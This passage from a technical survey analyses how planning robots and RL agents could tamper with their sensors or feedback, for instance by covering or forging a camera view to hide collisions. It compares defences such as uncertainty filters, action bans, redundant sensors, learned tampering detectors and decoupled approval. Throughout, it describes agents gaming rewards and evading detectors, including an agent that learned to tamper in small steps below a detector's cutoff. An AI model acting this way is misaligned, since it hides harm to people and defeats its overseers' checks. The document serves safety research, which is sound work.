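If the planner adds the full cost of a collision, 10, whenever the camera can't show the corridor, the covered route costs 1.5 + 10 = 11.5, and the robot takes the detour, which costs 3. Adding anything above 1.5 would be enough to make the covered route cost more than the detour.

The robot could instead put a still picture of an empty corridor in front of its lens, which takes 1 unit of time. The camera then delivers a clear view, so the charge doesn't apply. The recorded cost is 1 for the drive plus 1 for the picture, which is less than the 3 for the best honest option. If the picture raises the chance of a collision to 40%, as tape does, the true cost is 6. The rule therefore removes the gain from blanking the camera, but removes the gain from forging a view only if the forgery takes more than 2 units of time. That threshold depends on the honest alternatives.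 If the detour took 20 units and a strict limit ruled out the direct route, the robot would gain from any forgery that took less than 19.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same principle to rewards. A reward function only has to reward the agent when it has clearly completed its task, which gives the agent a reason to produce a record that clearly shows it did so.

The rule causes needless stops. Suppose the camera takes one image a second, and 1% of the images are unreadable at random because of glare or lost frames. A robot that stops at every unreadable image would stop at least once on 45% of one-minute trips. Designers could let it drive on through gaps of up to two seconds, but then it could also cover its lens for two seconds while it passes a crowded doorway.

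The full charge is also too high in most cases where the robot can't see. If the lens fogs up in a building where the chance of a collision is only 1%, the direct route has a true cost of 1.1. The rule raises this to 11, so the robot takes the detour and loses 1.9 units. Charging only the expected harm would avoid this loss, but it requires a correct belief update, which the rule lets designers do without.

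### Counting unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

In a learned system, the designers can instead count a prediction as unsafe when the world model has little data to support it. Seo and colleagues built this into a latent safety filter. They illustrate the problem with a simulated car and a world model whose training data never included a danger zone. The model predicted that a car driving into the zone would jump to a safe place, so a filter that relies on such predictions would let the car drive in.

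Their filter adds an ensemble, a group of $K$ networks that all predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random settings, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. Each network returns a probability distribution $p_k$, and the filter measures their disagreement as

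$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

where $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If the outcome is random and every network predicts the same wide spread, the terms cancel and $u$ is zero. It is large only if the networks predict different things. The filter then replaces the classifier's margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

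where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. A transition now counts as a failure if the classifier recognises one or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. Because the safety value keeps the lowest margin along the way, one unfamiliar step is enough to mark a whole plan as unsafe.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without losing the top one. Over 1,000 random starts, the arm failed on 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. But the uncertainty-aware filter replaced 38% of the arm's actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and the arm ran out of time on 8% of attempts instead of 1%. The arm still succeeded slightly more often with the uncertainty-aware filter, on 72% of attempts compared with 68%. A variant that didn't separate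 disagreement from random variation cut failures to 18%, but the arm ran out of time on 28% of attempts.

Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ from held-out recordings so that familiar situations rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but not the number of dangers the filter misses. In a test with a simulated car, raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

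Judging by the formula, this filter would probably stop a robot from covering its lens if the recordings contain no covered lens, because the networks would disagree about what follows. If the recordings contain many, every network predicts the same black image, $u$ is close to zero, and the filter allows the move. The protection therefore fades as the robot gains experience with covered lenses. The people in the corridor don't affect $u$, because the networks predict the next latent state and not the harm. Even if the networks did allow for a hidden person, her presence would count as random variation, which the formula removes on purpose.

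### Adjusting caution to prediction errors

The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* shows this with a simulated car that drives onto a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. In a simulation of a robot arm, the same measure rose above the threshold so often that the arm stalled.

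The filter proposed in that paper compares each prediction with what the sensors deliver next. At every step, it computes the distance $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$ between the latent state encoded from the new observation and the one the world model had predicted. It derives a radius $q$ from past errors and rates the next action by the worst safety value within that radius of the predicted latent state:

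$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le q} V(z)$$

$\bar V$ is close to the ordinary safety value when errors are small, and the filter intervenes earlier as they grow. The radius tends to widen for the next steps after an error falls outside it, and it can shrink again after a run of errors inside it. The designers choose what share of errors should fall outside the radius in the long run, and they cap the radius so that the filter doesn't search through latent states that make no physical sense.

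In one test, a real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin while the world model received camera images ten frames late, about two-thirds of a second. The late images looked ordinary, so the ensemble hardly reacted. But they didn't match the arm's movements, so the prediction errors stayed high. The adaptive filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best alternative.

If a prankster held a photograph in front of the lens, the view wouldn't change as the robot moved, which would probably cause a similar mismatch. But if the robot puts up the photograph itself, its world model may correctly predict the unchanging view, leaving no error. Prediction errors can therefore reveal only tampering that the world model fails to predict, and the planner has no reason to choose that kind. Covering the lens could even make this filter less cautious, because black images are easier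 to predict than a busy corridor. The errors would shrink while the lens was covered, and the radius would shrink with them.

The adaptive filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the alternatives, and in simulation the arm left more tasks unfinished. With the settings for the real arm, the filter formally guarantees only a 75% chance that the share of errors outside the radius is at most 45% plus an allowance that shrinks over time. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of failures.

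### The price of refusing

Any filter can prevent every collision by refusing to let the robot move, so a low failure rate means little unless we also know how often the filter refuses safe actions. Mootz and colleagues compare filters that accept the same share of dangerous actions by counting how many safe ones each refuses.

Mootz and colleagues group recorded actions into cells, so that each cell holds similar actions taken in similar latent states. If a cell contains both safe and dangerous actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell can't refuse the dangerous ones without refusing the safe ones. The *overlap* is the share of all safe actions that lie in these mixed cells. Mootz and colleagues prove that if such a filter accepts none of the recorded dangerous actions, it must refuse at least this share of the safe actions.

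If the latent state encodes only the black image, drives with a covered lens share a mixed cell, and the filter blocks even the harmless ones. This removes the robot's gain from covering the lens itself, but it also causes another needless stop when the lens has only fogged up.

In Mootz and colleagues' experiment, a planner steered a ball through a simulated maze with one block in a random place. Only the camera showed the block, while the robot's other readings gave the ball's position and speed. The researchers calibrated three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

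| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Dangers caused by the block accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's latent state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| The output of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut this to 7%. It did better than the filter on the world model's latent state because the world model's own encoder had discarded information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, the latent-state filter gave the same result for both scenes every time.

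That filter accepted 15% of the dangers caused by the block, even though it met the 2% limit on average. Tampering could go unnoticed in the same way. If drives with a covered lens made up 1% of the dangerous cases in the calibration data, a filter could accept all of them and still stay within a 2% limit.

Stricter limits make the filters refuse more actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the accepted share of dangers from 2% to 0.2%, the filter on the world model's latent state refused 67% of safe actions and the one with the separate encoder refused 28%. These figures come from one maze and one world model. The calibration also used random actions, so the limit may not hold when a planner chooses the actions.

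### Scoring the whole history

A cost function that receives only the latest image can't distinguish an empty corridor from a photograph of one. But the robot's own records show that it put up the photograph. Everitt and colleagues state in Claim 7 that a reward function computed on the whole history of actions and observations can avoid the tampering problem if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task.

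A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history, so the record shows whether the agent has followed the policy so far. The reward function can stop giving reward as soon as the agent departs from it. In the grid with the fake diamonds, such a function gives reward only if the agent takes one step up, then moves right, then stops. An agent that steps on the square with the fake diamond loses the reward.

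Everitt and colleagues call this solution "perhaps impractical". Designers who could write down such a reward function would already have the policy and could install it directly. They need a function that recognises harm in any history, including histories they never thought of. They can't list every case, because even five possible actions and ten kinds of image give about $10^{34}$ histories of 20 steps. They would have to learn the function from labelled examples, and it could then confuse harm with the appearance of harm, as a learned cost on images can.

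A cost on beliefs is easier to handle, because a belief summarises the history. With either kind of cost, the robot must not be able to erase the record. If a restart wipes the log, the robot can put up the photograph, restart and begin a new history that doesn't include having put it up. Everitt and colleagues add that a history-based function doesn't help if the agent replaces the function itself, since the old one then no longer penalises anything.

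### Forbidding actions

The planner can enforce a rule such as "never cover the lens" without estimating the state of the world, because it has an exact record of its own commands and can discard every plan that contains a forbidden one. In the covered-camera example, that leaves the detour at 3 and the direct route at 4, so the robot takes the detour.

The rule works only for the actions on its list. If it forbids tape but not photographs, the robot can still get a recorded cost of 2. The list also has to refer to commands that the robot has. Designers can easily forbid it to switch off the camera, restart the computer or turn the camera beyond a certain angle, because the effect on the sensor follows from the command alone. Parking a trolley in front of the camera is harder to forbid, because the robot does it with ordinary driving commands, and whether they block the view depends on where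 the trolley and the people are. To forbid that, the planner again needs an estimate of the world.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe a simulated world where an agent can disturb the objects that store its feedback. The agent can move them indirectly, so a ban on touching them would not fully protect them. Kumar and colleagues also point out that one high-level action can start a long series of small ones. If a robot's planner chooses among instructions such as "clear the corridor", a single permitted instruction could lead the robot to leave a trolley in front of the camera.

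Bans also remove useful actions. A robot that may never cover its lens can't wipe it with a cloth, and one that may never look down can't check the floor for cables. Designers can bolt the camera in place so that no plan can turn it, but then the robot can't look around a corner.

### Adding sensors

Adding a sensor increases the time needed to hide the same harm. Suppose the robot can disable any sensor in half a unit of time, and the safety cost counts a collision if at least one sensor registers it. Taking the direct route and hiding all the evidence takes 1.5 units of time with one sensor, 2 with two, and 2.5 with three. It takes as long as the detour, 3 units, only when there are four sensors.

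The same sensors protect much better against random faults. If each fails independently on 1% of trips, all three fail together on one trip in a million. Engineers who rely on that figure will overestimate the protection against a planner that gains from hiding a collision, because it will disable all three on the same trip.

A single action may also defeat several sensors. Switching off the lights blinds every ordinary camera, a parked trolley can block a camera and a laser scanner together, and a power cut disables everything. Using sensors that work in different ways helps, since a bumper still registers a collision in the dark. But if the robot pushes a trolley into someone, the person never touches the bumper.

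Designers also have to decide how to combine the readings. If any one sensor can raise the alarm, three sensors with a false-alarm rate of 2% each give a combined rate of about 6%. A majority vote among the three reduces false alarms, but then the robot has to disable only two sensors instead of all three. An extra sensor used only in training, as in the experiment with heated wax, can help the model learn which actions reduce the risk, but it leaves no independent record at run time.

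Kumar and colleagues discuss placing feedback mechanisms where the agent can hardly reach them and cross-checking several of them. They expect this isolation to be harder in the real world than in their simulation, because the agent must interact with its human supervisors. Tampering is most likely when the feedback depends on things the agent must handle to do its job. By that standard, a camera on the ceiling is safer than one on the robot, because the robot moves its own camera whenever it turns.

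An independent check can also be expensive. In one example, an AI that runs a trading firm finds a way to alter the program that values the firm's assets. The owners could discover this by regularly selling all the assets for cash, but the sales would lose money.

### Penalising tampering in general

A penalty on tampering itself would apply to every method of tampering, but the planner may not be able to compute it. A detector has to work from the same images or latent states that the tampering distorts, so a photograph that produces a falsely low safety cost may also go undetected.

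*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested a learned penalty in REALab, a simulated world where the agent's task is to collect apples. REALab stores the reward as the distance between two blocks on the ground, so the agent can also increase its reward by moving a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1, and a large one worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor.

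An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ignored most of the apples and tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues then trained a network on labelled recordings to detect tampering. In a test on an agent that was not in its training data, the network detected every episode with tampering. They used its output as a penalty on the reward and ended an episode whenever the predicted probability of tampering exceeded 50%.

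The agent trained under this penalty tampered in 84% of episodes, although the detector had been accurate before an agent trained against it. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the cutoff.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. If the detector plays no part in the agent's objective, neither training nor planning directly rewards plans that fool it. But if the detector raises an alarm, the designers have an agent they can't use. If they keep changing the design until the alarm stops, they may end up selecting one that evades the detector.

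### Separating the feedback from the action

Uesato and colleagues propose *decoupled approval*, which doesn't depend on detecting tampering. In ordinary training, an agent receives a score for the action it takes, so the corrupted score reinforces any action that corrupted it. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, $k$. The rating covers long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead. Training then changes only how likely the agent is to choose $k$.

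Suppose collecting an apple deserves a rating of 1 and moving a block deserves 0, but moving a block adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, the apple gets 1 and the block gets 10. Now suppose the agent takes each action half the time and requests a rating for an independently chosen action. Whichever action is being rated, there is a 50% chance that the agent is moving a block, which adds 5 to the rating on average. The average rating is therefore $1 + 5 = 6$ for the apple and $0 + 5 = 5$ for the block, so training favours the apple.

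Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true rating, $c$ the corruption, and $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ the change to the policy that makes $k$ more likely. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

Because the corruption depends on $a$ and not on $k$, we can factor out its average. The final factor is always zero, so the corruption does not affect the product.

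The table gives the results in the apple task. The ranges cover two learning algorithms.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% to 26% | 9.5 to 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% to 12% | 11.9 to 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

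Most of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that optimises only one step ahead has no incentive to seek out the blocks, though it did pick one up when its route to the apples went past it. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The 6% in the last row was probably accidental, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks.

These results depend on accurate approval. In the experiments, the approval came from a network that had learned with access to the true rewards, and training took around 100 million steps. Human supervisors would have to rate actions that the agent never carries out, which may be harder than rating actions they can observe.

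The proof also assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every rating. Suppose instead that moving a block persuades the supervisor that moving blocks is worth 10, without changing the rating for apples. In the example above, the block's average rating is still 5, but the apple's falls to 1, so training favours the block. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, and it doesn't strictly hold in REALab either.

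For observation tampering, the supervisor's information matters more. Kumar and colleagues note that the formal model lets an agent corrupt the supervisor's answer but not the information behind it, whereas covering a lens corrupts the information. If a supervisor watches through the robot's camera, every rating after the lens is covered is based on a black image. The method can still help beforehand, because the supervisor rates "cover the lens" while the camera still works. A planner that scores predicted harm with its present model has a similar advantage.

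Success in REALab is also limited evidence that a design works. Agents could collect the apples without noticing the blocks, so the researchers had to place the blocks closer for some agents to discover tampering. Kumar and colleagues think REALab can be used to find bad designs, but not to show that a good one will work elsewhere.

*MONA* developed the approval side of this work further in 2025. It trains an agent to maximise, one step at a time, the sum of the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Unless the overseer approves, a robot trained this way has no reason to spend half a unit of time covering its lens to get a lower cost later.

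The agent can still tamper in ways that lower its recorded cost within a single step, as when a robot turns its camera away while it drives past a doorway. *MONA* accepts this on the view that single-step exploits are easier to deal with. The agent also can't discover a good long-term plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. That is a serious loss for a design like LeCun's, which has a world model so that it can search through long plans.

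### The designs compared

| Design | Distortions it blocks | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge for a missing view | Tape, darkness and other blank views | The robot recognises a missing view, and forging one is expensive | Stops and detours when the view fails by accident |
| Penalty on ensemble disagreement | Tricks unlike anything in the recordings | The networks disagree where data are scarce | Many more interventions, and more tasks that run out of time |
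| Caution based on prediction errors | Distortions that the world model fails to predict | New observations reveal the model's mistakes | About twice the computing time, and more unfinished tasks |
| Separate safety encoder | None directly, but it keeps visible dangers that the world model drops | Correct labels, and use that resembles the calibration data | A second encoder, and refusal of some safe actions |
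| Cost on the whole history | Tricks that leave a trace in the record | A record the robot can't erase, and a function that interprets it correctly | A function about as hard to write as the right policy |
| Ban on certain actions | The tricks on the list | A complete list, and effects that follow from the command alone | Loss of legitimate uses of the same actions |
| Redundant sensors | Tricks that leave at least one sensor working | No cheap action defeats them all | Extra hardware and more false alarms |
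| Learned tampering penalty | Tampering that the detector recognises | The agent can't find the detector's gaps | Labelled examples of tampering, and false confidence if the agent evades the detector |
| Decoupled approval | Corruption that raises all ratings equally | An accurate supervisor with uncorrupted information | A great deal of supervision, and no long-term plans beyond the supervisor's foresight |
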